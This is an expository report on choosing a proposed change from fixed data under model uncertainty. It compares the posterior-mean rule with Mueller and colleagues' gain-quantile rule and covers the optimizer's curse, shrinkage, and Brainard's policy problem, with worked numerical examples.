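# Posterior-mean and pessimistic choice under model uncertainty: when ignoring uncertainty makes proposed changes harmful

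## Proposing a change from limited data

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study a problem in which a decision maker has a fixed set of data and a statistical model fitted to it, and must choose between several possible changes and leaving things as they are. The decision maker can't test a change first or choose again after seeing the result.

The *status quo* is leaving things as they are. The *gain* of a change is its expected outcome minus the expected outcome under the status quo, so the status quo has a gain of zero. A change does *harm* if its true gain is negative.

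*Learning Optimal Interventions* (Mueller, Reshef and colleagues, 2017) works through two cases of this kind. The first uses data on news articles, including features such as word count and the subjectivity of the title, and how often readers shared each article. The aim is to find edits that would bring an existing article more shares. The second uses gene activity in 161 samples of unaltered yeast to pick one gene to switch off so that the activity of a target gene falls. In both, the model learns from unaltered articles or yeast but is used to predict the effect of altering them. The paper therefore assumes that the same relation between features and outcome holds before and after the change, which rules out hidden common causes. If famous writers produce longer articles and also draw more readers, but the data do not record fame, the model will wrongly predict that padding an article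 brings more shares.

Much of the engineering literature calls this task offline optimisation. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes it as fitting a *surrogate* (an easily computed stand-in for the unknown outcome function) to past pairs of options and noisy outcomes, then searching the surrogate for the best option without testing any more options in reality. When experiments continue, an uncertain option has an added benefit, because trying it provides information. That benefit disappears when one choice must be made from fixed data, and the remaining dispute is whether uncertainty should count against an option or not count at all.

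Keeping the status quo can be a reasonable choice when data are limited. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) used 1,891 cases to look for improvements to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, consult when deciding on release before trial. The existing rule always gives the same recommendation on the same facts, so the data contained no cases with the same facts but a different recommendation, and evaluating any alternative required extrapolation. For the overall recommendation (release on a signature, or only on cash bail), the data were too noisy to identify an improvement with reasonable certainty, so their method kept the existing rule.

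Proposed changes also disappoint more often than their proposers expect. According to slides from Microsoft (2009), a third of the ideas tested in experiments at the company significantly improved the metric they targeted, a third made no significant difference, and a third significantly worsened it. Half of the experiments at Amazon failed to show an improvement, according to the same slides. Presumably someone thought each of these ideas was worth building. A decision maker who cannot run the experiment faces a similar mix without a way to tell which changes help.

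### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before the data come in. Past experiments suggest a sensible prior for a gain. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) plots the effects of changes in three experimentation programmes at Netflix, and the effects centre around zero with a wide spread. Bayes' formula multiplies the prior probability of each possible gain by the probability of the observed data given that gain, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*.

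Suppose the prior for the gain from a change is normal (bell-shaped) with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, where the standard deviation measures typical distance from the mean. The data give an estimated gain of 1.56 with a standard error of 3.75, which is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If that error is also normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate. The weight on the estimate is $5^2/(5^2+3.75^2) = 0.64$, so the posterior mean is $0.64 \times 1.56 = 1.0$. The posterior standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.64} \times 3.75 = 3$, so the true gain could be well above or below 1.

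That pull towards zero matters more when the decision maker has looked through more options. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study the choice of the top-scoring of $N$ candidates using a predictor whose errors average zero. The top scorer tends to be a candidate that the predictor overrated, and the over-prediction grows like $\sqrt{\ln N}$. With 1,000 candidates, their bounds put the average over-prediction in the worst case between about 2 and 5.3 standard deviations of the predictor's error. A prior corrects for this if it matches the real spread of gains, but hardly at all if it is far too wide.

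The 5% *quantile* of the posterior for the gain is the value that the true gain has a 5% probability of falling below. For a normal distribution, a quantile equals the mean plus $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is $-1.645$ for the 5% quantile and 0 for the 50% quantile, which is therefore the mean.

These probabilities describe uncertainty about the world given one fixed data set. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) contrasts this with the frequentist approach, which holds the truth fixed and evaluates a method over the many data sets that might have been observed. A 5% posterior probability of harm therefore applies to this particular change, and it depends on the prior.

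The other point is that a gain compares *expected* outcomes, so it leaves out ordinary luck. A well-edited article can flop because a bigger story broke that morning, and the edit did no harm in the present sense. Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, call luck of this sort aleatory uncertainty and call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Only more or better information reduces the epistemic kind. (They add that the line between the two is often blurry, which is true, but here the posterior for the gain covers just the epistemic part.)

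### Uncertainty that grows away from the data

*Gaussian process regression*, which Mueller and colleagues use throughout, is a common model when the outcome depends on many features. It puts a prior on the whole function from features to expected outcome. Under this prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a *kernel* sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, usually less the further apart the inputs are. With a prior mean of zero and a single noiseless observation, the posterior mean at another input is $\rho$ times the observed value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the values at the two inputs. The posterior standard deviation there is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the prior one. Under the popular squared-exponential kernel, an input 0.3 length scales away (the length scale is the kernel's unit of distance) has $\rho =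 0.96$ and keeps 29% of the prior standard deviation. At one length scale, $\rho$ is 0.61 and 80% remains. At three, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the observation has almost no effect. With more data the algebra needs matrices, but far from the observations the mean and uncertainty still return to their prior values.

This property is useful because many other models give no such warning. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how a search that keeps following a surrogate's predicted improvements moves away from the data and accumulates errors. The property is limited, however, because the posterior variance does not depend on the observed outcomes. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the variance depends only on the positions of the inputs. A surprising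 outcome therefore leaves the uncertainty band as wide as an expected one would, and the band can be no more reliable than the kernel.

What a proposal needs is the uncertainty of the gain, and the gain is a difference between two values of the function. In slides for a talk on the same work, Mueller, Reshef and colleagues (2016) write out its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gain}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{after}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{before}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{after},\text{before}).$$

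The covariance term can cancel most of the sum of the two variances. Suppose an article's expected outcomes before and after a small edit each have standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The variance of the gain is then $1 + 1 - 1.9 = 0.1$, and its standard deviation is about 0.32. We can therefore be fairly sure that a small edit helps an article even when we are quite unsure how popular the article will be.

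### Three things "harmful" can mean

People call a proposed change harmful in three senses, and an argument for caution that works in one of them may fail in another.

A change may have a *negative average gain*, meaning that it makes things worse when averaged over the posterior. Anyone who chooses by the posterior mean will reject it, because keeping the status quo has a gain of zero.

A change can have a high probability of a negative gain even when its average gain is high. For example, a change that loses 0.1 with probability 60% and gains 5 with probability 40% has an average gain of 1.94.

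A change may also cause a large loss in the cases where it does harm. For example, it might bring a gain of 1 with probability 99% and a loss of 50 with probability 1%. The average gain is still positive, at 0.49, and harm is very unlikely, but most people would still want to know about the possible loss of 50.

Throughout this report, "chance of harm" means the probability that the true gain is below zero. The *average shortfall* combines this probability with the size of the loss. It is the mean loss, counting any gain as zero, and equals the chance of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. It is 0.06 for the change that usually loses a little and 0.5 for the one that rarely loses a lot.

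### Changes A and B

A decision maker is considering two changes. Change A has a normal posterior gain with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, as in the noisy-estimate example above. Change B's is also normal, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3. (Under the same prior, B's posterior follows from an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.30, so B can be thought of as a change whose gain the data measure much more precisely.) The two gains are independent, which is reasonable if the status-quo outcome is well known. Otherwise, both gains would be differences from the same uncertain number and would tend to rise and fall together.

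The chance of harm depends on how many standard deviations zero lies below the mean. For A this is $1/3$, so a normal variable falls below zero with probability 36.9%. For B it is $0.6/0.3 = 2$, which gives 2.3%.

For a normal gain with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average shortfall is

$$\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the probability to the left of a point. For A that is $3 \times 0.3774 - 1 \times 0.3694 = 0.76$. For B it is $0.3 \times 0.0540 - 0.6 \times 0.02275$, or about 0.003. Dividing by the chance of harm gives the average loss in the cases where there is one: 2.1 for A and 0.11 for B.

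The 5% quantiles are $1 - 1.645 \times 3 = -3.9$ for A and $0.6 - 1.645 \times 0.3 = 0.11$ for B.

| | Change A | Change B | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the gain | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Chance of harm | 37% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Average loss when harm occurs | 2.1 | 0.11 | none |
| Average shortfall | 0.76 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5% quantile of the gain | −3.9 | +0.11 | 0 |

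Someone who follows the posterior-mean rule chooses A, because its posterior mean gain of 1 is higher than B's 0.6. Someone who follows the gain-quantile rule at 5% chooses B. If A were the only change available, they would do nothing, because the 5% quantile of A's gain is −3.9, which is below zero.

Neither of them has made an arithmetic error. The posterior-mean rule already counts A's losses, since A's mean of 1 is an average upside of 1.76 minus the shortfall of 0.76, with gains and losses weighted equally. To prefer B, one has to give losses more weight than gains or doubt the numbers. Mueller and colleagues give losses more weight, and their slides state the philosophy behind this: "Doing nothing is greatly preferred to causing harm."

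### Five rules and three questions

There are five candidate rules for this decision. The posterior-mean rule, which Petrik and colleagues call *greedy*, selects the change with the highest average gain. The gain-quantile rule selects the change with the highest lower quantile of the gain, or no change if none of these quantiles is above zero. The lower-confidence-bound rule scores each option separately, by its estimated outcome minus a multiple of its standard error. A regret rule is designed to keep the gap between the truly best option and the chosen one small. The last rule selects the change with the highest average gain among those that stay under a set limit on harm.

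The best rule for choosing a change depends on whether the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, which options the data cover, and how serious a harm is compared with a missed gain.

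## The case for choosing the highest posterior mean

The posterior-mean rule selects Change A over Change B despite A's 37% chance of harm. No other rule does better on average if the posterior is right and utility is linear in the outcome. The posterior is right if the prior matches how gains actually vary and the model correctly describes how the data arise. Linear utility means that losing one unit is as bad as gaining one unit is good.

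### The proof

Let $D$ be the data and $g_i$ the true gain of option $i$. Option 0 is the status quo, so $g_0 = 0$. The posterior mean gain of option $i$ is $\mu_i = E[g_i \mid D]$, and the rule chooses the option $i^*$ for which this is largest. Then

$$E[g_{i^*} \mid D] = \mu_{i^*} = \max_i \mu_i,$$

$$\max_i \mu_i \ge \mu_0 = 0.$$

The first line holds because the data determine which option the rule chooses, so the expected gain of the choice is that option's posterior mean. The second holds because the status quo is one of the options. The result doesn't depend on the number of options.

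Any other rule that uses the same data picks some option $j$, whose expected gain $\mu_j$ can't exceed the largest of the $\mu_i$. This is true for every data set, so it is also true on average over data sets.

For example, suppose a single proposed change has the same prior standard deviation (5) and standard error (3.75) as Change A. The posterior mean is 0.64 times the estimate, so the rule adopts the change whenever the estimate is positive. Averaged over the possible true gains and estimates, the rule gains 1.6 per decision, counting each rejection as zero. No other rule using the same estimate has a higher average gain.

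An average is more persuasive to someone who makes many decisions. In a single choice, A turns out better than B with a probability of only 55%. An organisation that faces 100 independent choices like this one and takes A every time has a 91% chance of ending up with a larger total than if it had taken B every time, and its expected lead is 40. (Independence matters a lot here. A hundred changes scored by one flawed model can all go wrong together.)

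### Searching over many candidates

The size of the search does not enter the calculation, which may seem suspicious to someone used to correcting for multiple comparisons. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that the posterior needs no correction for selection when the true effects and the data are drawn jointly and the selection then acts on the pairs. If we drew a very large number of such pairs and discarded every pair whose data would not have put this candidate on top, we would still keep every pair whose data match what we actually observed, because the selection depends on the data alone. The spread of true effects among those matching pairs would therefore be the same as before the selection.

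The paper also gives an example that does need an adjustment, in which the size of an effect is estimated using only the experiments that passed a company's launch criteria. A prior fitted only to those experiments will be too optimistic. The posterior has to be based on all the data that the search used, including the results for rejected candidates.

### The optimizer's curse

Most decision makers rank options by raw estimates instead of posterior means, so they tend to overrate the option that ranks first, as in Ma and Zhao's search over many candidates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased.

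Their first example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option and takes its estimate at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

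Ben-Haim gives a short proof that covers options of any value. Let $V_i$ be the unbiased estimate of the true value $v_i$, let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $k$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - v_k \;\ge\; V_k - v_k.$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $k$, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The last term is zero on average because the estimate of $k$ is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left is at least zero on average.

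The three options with equal values are a kind of worst case, since there is no better option to find. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with different true values. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, their 2006 paper reported an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced this to an error in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. The reported 73% chance of choosing the best option was correct. The disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested as the true values move apart. With a separation of 2, the corrected figure is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

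The highest of the three estimates averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's true value of 1. But the decision maker misses the best option 27% of the time, so the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, or 0.54 less than the estimate. The old figure thus matches the gap between the highest estimate and the value of the best option, while the corrected figure measures the gap between that estimate and the value of the chosen option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the difference between these two gaps always equals the regret, which here is 0.32.

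They also point out that regret depends only on which option someone chooses, not on its estimated value. In their simulations of experiments with equally noisy arms, choosing the arm with the highest uncorrected average gave the lowest regret whenever the arms truly differed. Correcting the winner's estimate can even make the decision harder, because corrections tend to make the estimate more variable, and a manager may then be unable to tell whether the winner beats the existing default.

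The disappointment is smaller when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the decision maker is not disappointed on average.

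### How shrinkage removes the disappointment

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by posterior mean, which they call "disciplined skepticism". With a normal prior and normal errors, the posterior mean is the same weighted average as for Change A, with weight $\alpha = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ on the estimate, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prior and $\sigma$ is that of the errors.

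Suppose the prior mean is 0 and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. The highest of three raw estimates then averages 1.20, while its posterior mean and the true value of the chosen option both average 0.60. With ten options, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18, while the posterior mean and the true value both average 1.09. Someone who believes the raw estimates is more disappointed after the larger search (by 1.09 instead of 0.60) but still ends up with a better option, so the curse is a reason to distrust the winning estimate but not to search less.

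In the example where every option is worth zero, the right prior has no spread. Then $\alpha$ is 0 and every posterior mean is 0, so the expected value of the chosen option is also 0.

The remedy works because a posterior mean is unbiased given the data, which means that among all the cases with the same estimates, the true values average out to the posterior mean. A raw estimate is unbiased in a different sense. If the true value is held fixed and the study is repeated many times, the estimates average out to the true value. In a passage quoted by a commenter on the blogger lukeprog's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler argue that being unbiased given the data is what matters, since a person making a decision knows the estimates but not the truth.

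When all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinkage lowers them but doesn't change their order, so the choice stays the same. Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Another commenter on lukeprog's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label of 50. The other nine have labels with large random errors, and the highest of these is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the one with the exact label.

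titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulates the same thing for a charity evaluator who compares 30 programmes. The number of lives each programme saves varies with a standard deviation of 100. Half of the programmes are "grounded", with an error of 50 in their estimates, and half are "speculative", with an error of 200. Picking the highest raw estimate leads to a speculative programme 93% of the time, and this is usually a mistake. Simply ignoring all the speculative programmes saves nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then picks a grounded programme 90% of the time, and saves more lives on average than with either of the other approaches.

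Describing the posterior-mean rule as ignoring uncertainty is somewhat unfair, because noisy estimates are shrunk substantially before the rule is applied. Change A's raw estimate shrank from 1.56 to 1.0, while B's precise estimate of 0.60 hardly moved. The rule does not account for only the uncertainty that remains after shrinkage.

Calculating the posterior mean requires a value for $\tau$, the prior's standard deviation, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from. A *hierarchical* model estimates the prior's centre and spread from the results for many options together. If the estimates from a long series of past changes have a standard deviation of 6.25, and each has a standard error of 3.75, the true gains must have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{6.25^2-3.75^2} = 5$. This subtraction requires accurate standard errors, which titotal notes are hard to get for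 something like the cost of saving a life, where much of the error comes from assumptions and guesses. Titotal reports that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes no explicit correction for the curse. But GiveWell does multiply the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers a series of separate decisions, each between two options with uncertain payoffs. It is sensible to take the option with the higher expected payoff each time, but adding up the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole series. In his view, the curse is this over-optimistic total, not bad decisions. He is right if the expected payoffs make good use of the available information, or if all the estimates are equally noisy. But when raw estimates are of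 very unequal quality, the noise also leads to worse choices, as titotal's simulation shows.

A reader of Gelman's post noted that the curse seemed to contradict the tower property of expectations (the average of conditional averages equals the overall average). The reader then worked out that it does not, because the payoffs in the example are estimates from samples, not true conditional averages. Gelman, Rogard and Lu proposed hierarchical Bayesian inference as one remedy in their 2007 paper "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", independently of Smith and Winkler.

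### Averaging the outcome or plugging in an average

One shortcut resembles the posterior-mean rule but can do much worse. The decision maker replaces each unknown parameter in the model with its average value and optimises as if these values were certain, rather than averaging the outcome over the posterior. The two methods give the same answer when the outcome is linear in the unknown parameters, but otherwise they can disagree badly.

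The classic example comes from economic policy. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy will act. In a simple version, the policymaker chooses the size $x$ of an intervention, and the outcome is $a$ times $x$. The target is $y$, and the loss is the squared miss, $(y-ax)^2$. The effect $a$ is uncertain, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected loss is then

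$$E[(y-ax)^2] = (y-mx)^2 + s^2x^2.$$

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance that the intervention creates, which grows with the square of the intervention's size.

Doing nothing means setting $x=0$, which gives an expected loss of $y^2$. The plug-in policy treats $a$ as if it were exactly $m$ and sets $x = y/m$. This makes the first term zero and the second $s^2y^2/m^2$, so the policy does worse than doing nothing whenever $s$ is larger than $m$.

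The full Bayesian policy minimises the whole expression. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{m\,y}{m^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{with expected loss } \frac{s^2}{m^2+s^2}\,y^2.$$

That loss is below $y^2$ however large $s$ is, as long as $m$ and $y$ aren't zero. A very small intervention reduces the average miss in proportion to its size but adds variance only in proportion to its size squared, so some intervention is always small enough to be worth making.

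| Ratio of $s$ to $m$ | Plug-in loss | Bayesian loss | Loss from doing nothing | Bayesian intervention as a share of the plug-in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 20% |

(Losses are multiples of $y^2$.)

In the bottom row, the posterior standard deviation of the effect is twice its mean. The plug-in policy then has four times the expected loss of doing nothing, while the Bayesian policy still has a fifth less expected loss than doing nothing. Both policies are based on the same data and the same posterior, but the plug-in policy uses only the posterior mean.

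Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, applied this reasoning to the Federal Reserve, which critics were accusing of doing too little for a weak economy. Williams concluded that the best policy was more moderate than the critics wanted but still strong, and wrote that "uncertainty does not imply inaction". The model also included asset purchases by the central bank, whose effect was less certain than that of the interest rate. The best policy used the interest rate first and turned to asset purchases only once the rate had reached zero. This result follows from minimising an average loss, without any added penalty for uncertainty.

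The Bayesian answer is not always to do less. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, points out that uncertainty about an outside shock that adds to the outcome regardless of policy leaves Brainard's policy unchanged, because it raises the expected loss of every intervention equally. Barlevy also cites later models in which policymakers should respond more strongly under uncertainty than under certainty.

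The posterior-mean rule is cautious in Brainard's problem because the loss is squared, so missing the target by two units is four times as bad as missing it by one. If the policymaker wanted $ax$ to be as large as possible, the average outcome would be $mx$, and $s$ would not affect it. This suggests that a defender of the rule should tell someone who fears large losses to include that fear in the utility function and then maximise the posterior mean of utility.

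### What the rule does not promise

If utility is linear and the posterior is symmetric, a change that the rule selects can't have more than a one-half chance of harm, because its median gain equals its mean gain, which is positive. The chance can come very close to one half, though. If Change A had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 3 and the same mean gain of 1, the rule would still select it over B, despite a 48.7% chance of harm.

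When the posterior is skewed, the rule can choose a change that is much more likely to do harm. Suppose a change has a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 10% chance of gaining 20. Its mean gain is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times 20 = 1.1$, so the rule prefers it to both A and B. The probability of harm can be arbitrarily close to 100%, since a large enough prize can make up for any smaller probability of losing. Someone who takes one gamble of this kind will probably lose, but someone who takes 100 independent ones can expect to gain 110 in total and has only about a 2.4% chance of an overall loss.

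The guarantee is also an average over the possible truths and need not hold for each of them. Suppose a change has a true gain of −1 and its estimate has a standard error of 3.75. The estimate is positive 39% of the time, and under a prior centred on zero the rule then adopts the change. In cases like this, the rule does harm on average. Its overall average gain is still positive because the change helps in other cases, and how much weight those cases deserve depends on the prior.

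## The case for choosing the best lower quantile of the gain

Mueller and colleagues designed their rule for applications where "harmful intervention is drastically worse than proposing no change". In medicine, for example, most people judge a doctor more harshly for switching a stable patient to a drug that makes them worse than for failing to offer a slightly better one. The rule therefore proposes a change only if the model gives it a high probability of helping. In their supplement, they also justify the rule on the grounds that changes take effort and are only worth making when they are likely to bring a substantial benefit.

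### What the rule assumes

A list of features (covariates) $x$ describes an individual, such as an article, a patient or a yeast sample. A change turns $x$ into $T(x)$. The expected outcome is $f(x)$ before the change and $f(T(x))$ after it. The model has to learn the unknown function $f$ from unaltered individuals.

This only works under strong assumptions. The outcome has to equal $f$ of the covariates plus zero-mean noise that is independent of them, and $f$ has to stay the same whether the covariates arose naturally or someone set them. That excludes hidden common causes, such as a writer's unrecorded fame. The covariates must also influence the outcome, not the reverse.

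The rule further assumes that people carry out a change exactly. Mueller and colleagues give the example of making an article more positive. An editor who adds cheerful adjectives also makes the article longer, so a second covariate changes by accident. An editor who swaps existing words for more positive ones leaves the length alone, as the rule assumes. (The paper later relaxes this assumption for some causal structures.)

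Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks violate these conditions, but argue that the violations are sometimes small enough to ignore. The rule does not protect against violations, because its posterior covers only uncertainty from limited data and takes the assumptions as true. If there is a hidden common cause, collecting more data will make the model more confident in a wrong answer, and the rule will then approve harmful changes.

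### The objective and its formula

Let $D$ be the data and $C_x$ the set of feasible results of changing $x$. The rule chooses

$$T^*(x) = \underset{T(x)\in C_x}{\arg\max}\; Q_\alpha\big[f(T(x)) - f(x) \mid D\big],$$

where $Q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$ quantile of the gain. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the shrinkage weight that had the same letter above.) It lies between 0 and 0.5, and Mueller and colleagues use 0.05 in all their applications.

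With a Gaussian process, $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$ have a joint normal posterior. Let their means be $m_0$ and $m_1$, their standard deviations $s_0$ and $s_1$, and their correlation $\rho$. The difference of two jointly normal variables is also normal, so the gain is normal with mean $m_1 - m_0$. As before, its variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is $\rho s_0 s_1$. The quantile lies $z_\alpha$ standard deviations from the mean, so

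$$Q_\alpha = m_1 - m_0 + z_\alpha\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_0^2 - 2\rho s_0 s_1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, $z_\alpha$ is −1.645.

### Why the covariance matters

Suppose the expected outcomes before and after a change each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the mean gain is 0.8. The variance of the gain is $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$, so its standard deviation is 0.447. The 5% quantile is $0.8 - 1.645 \times 0.447 = 0.06$, which is above zero, so the change passes.

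If someone treated the two outcomes as independent, the variance of the gain would be 2 and the standard deviation 1.41. The 5% quantile would then be −1.53, so the same change would fail. It would need a mean gain of 2.33 to pass. With the actual mean gain of 0.8, it passes only if the correlation between the outcomes is above 0.88.

In the main text, Mueller and colleagues' formula for the quantile of the gain mistakenly multiplies $z_\alpha$ by the variance instead of its square root, the standard deviation. The proofs in their supplement use the correct formula. A rule coded from the main text would depend on the units. The change above would score $0.8 - 1.645 \times 0.2 = 0.47$ and pass if measured in thousands of shares, but would score $800 - 1.645 \times 200{,}000$, or about −328,000, and fail if measured in single shares.

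The covariance also lets small edits pass. If an edit raises one feature by a small amount $\delta$, the gain is roughly $\delta$ times the slope of $f$ in that direction. If the posterior for the slope has mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$, the 5% quantile of the gain is about $\delta(b - 1.645s)$, so a small edit passes when the posterior gives more than 95% probability that the slope is positive. Without the covariance term, the standard deviation of the gain would stay near 1.41 however small the edit, and no small edit could pass. Even leaving the article unchanged would have a 5% quantile of −2.33 instead of zero.

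This differs from Brainard's policy problem, in which some small intervention was always worth making because the penalty for uncertainty was a variance, which shrinks with the square of the intervention. The penalty here is a standard deviation, which shrinks only in proportion to the change, as the mean gain does. So if $b$ is below $1.645s$, making a small edit even smaller doesn't help it pass.

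### When the rule proposes nothing

Leaving $x$ unchanged gives a gain of zero with certainty, so the best lower quantile is never below zero. If some change has a 5% quantile above zero, its posterior probability of helping is at least 95%. Otherwise, the rule returns $x$ unchanged. If the posterior is right, the 95% bound holds no matter how many candidates the search covered. Mueller and colleagues also prove guarantees about the true gain under further conditions on the prior.

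An individual unlike any in the data will often get no proposal, even if the alternative's expected outcome is well known. Suppose an article is so unusual that the data provide no information about it. Its expected outcome then keeps the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If a conventional rewrite is known to have an expected outcome of 1, the gain from rewriting has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its 5% quantile is −0.645. Because this is negative, the rule proposes no rewrite. Smaller edits are rejected too, since the data provide no information about the slope near such an article. In their slides, Mueller and colleagues list this treatment of outliers as a property of the rule.

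The posterior-mean rule would choose the rewrite, which has an 84% chance of helping. The gain-quantile rule rejects it because nobody knows how good the original is, and it might be better than the rewrite.

### Bounding the gain or bounding the outcome

A simpler way to be cautious is to compute a lower bound on the outcome of each option and choose the option with the highest bound. Mueller and colleagues reject this because it can select a change whose expected gain under the model is negative.

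Suppose the current state has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a candidate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 5% quantile of the outcome is $2 - 1.645 \times 2 = -1.29$ for the current state and $1 - 1.645 \times 0.5 = 0.18$ for the candidate, so choosing the highest outcome quantile means switching to the candidate. But the expected gain is −1, and if the two outcomes are independent, the change has a 69% chance of doing harm. With a normal posterior, the gain-quantile rule never recommends a change with a negative expected gain, because any quantile below the median is also below the mean.

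The current state has a 6.7% chance of an expected outcome below −1, and the candidate has almost none. Someone who needs to avoid very low outcomes, whatever the cause, might sensibly take the candidate. A bound on the outcome suits that aim, but it doesn't assure them that the change improves on the current state.

If the expected outcome of the status quo is known exactly, the disagreement disappears, because the gain is then the outcome minus a constant. The choice of bound matters most when the model must estimate the outcomes of both the status quo and the proposed change, as with a new article that nobody has shared yet.

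A decision maker can also use bounds on outcomes more strictly. Makar, Johansson and colleagues (2019) learn a lower and an upper bound on the outcome of each alternative, because a simple bounding function can take less data to learn than the expected outcome, which may be complicated. Separate bounds alone establish an improvement only if the lower bound after the change is above the upper bound before it.

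That test is demanding. In the earlier example with a mean gain of 0.8, intervals extending 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean would run from −1.645 to 1.645 before the change and from −0.845 to 2.445 after it. They overlap, so the change fails. It would need a mean gain of 3.29 to pass, compared with 0.74 if the bound were placed on the gain itself. The requirement is higher because separate intervals don't account for the two errors mostly moving together.

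### How much weight the rule gives to losses

Choosing $\alpha$ means choosing how much worse a loss is than a gain of the same size. Suppose a decision maker counts every unit lost $w$ times and every unit gained once. They should accept a change if its average upside is more than $w$ times its average shortfall. For a normal gain that only just passes at 5%, the mean is 1.645 standard deviations, the average upside is 1.666 and the average shortfall is 0.021, so $\alpha = 5\%$ corresponds to a $w$ of about 80.

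| $\alpha$ | Mean gain needed, in standard deviations | Loss weight $w$ that accepts the same changes | Choice between A, B and no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 5.5 | B |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 28 | B |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 80 | B |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | about 690 | No change |

The conventional 5% is very cautious, since it amounts to weighting losses about 80 times as heavily as gains. That may be right for a surgeon but seems hard to defend for someone editing headlines. Someone who thinks that losing a unit is five times as bad as gaining one is good should use an $\alpha$ of about a quarter when deciding on a single change. A low $\alpha$ also leaves some margin for errors in the model, though nothing ties the size of that margin to the size of the errors.

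The choice between changes A and B is not especially sensitive to the exact value of $\alpha$. The rule chooses B for any $\alpha$ between 0.023 and 0.44. It prefers A only above that range and rejects both changes only below it.

The rule also favors the status quo. Suppose two hospitals have the same posterior, but one uses treatment 1 and the other uses treatment 2. The gain from moving from treatment 1 to treatment 2 has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If both hospitals use the 5% quantile, the first keeps treatment 1, because the quantile of the gain from switching is −0.645. The second keeps treatment 2, which has an 84% chance of being better. The hospitals treat their patients differently only because they started with different treatments. This is reasonable if causing harm is worse than allowing it to continue, but hard to justify otherwise.

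The rule has a different problem when the posterior isn't normal, because a quantile doesn't depend on how large the losses below it are. The change that gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 50 with probability 1% has a 5% quantile of 1, so the rule ranks it above B, whose quantile is 0.11. If the probability of the loss rises to 4%, the 5% quantile is still 1, but the average gain is −1.04.

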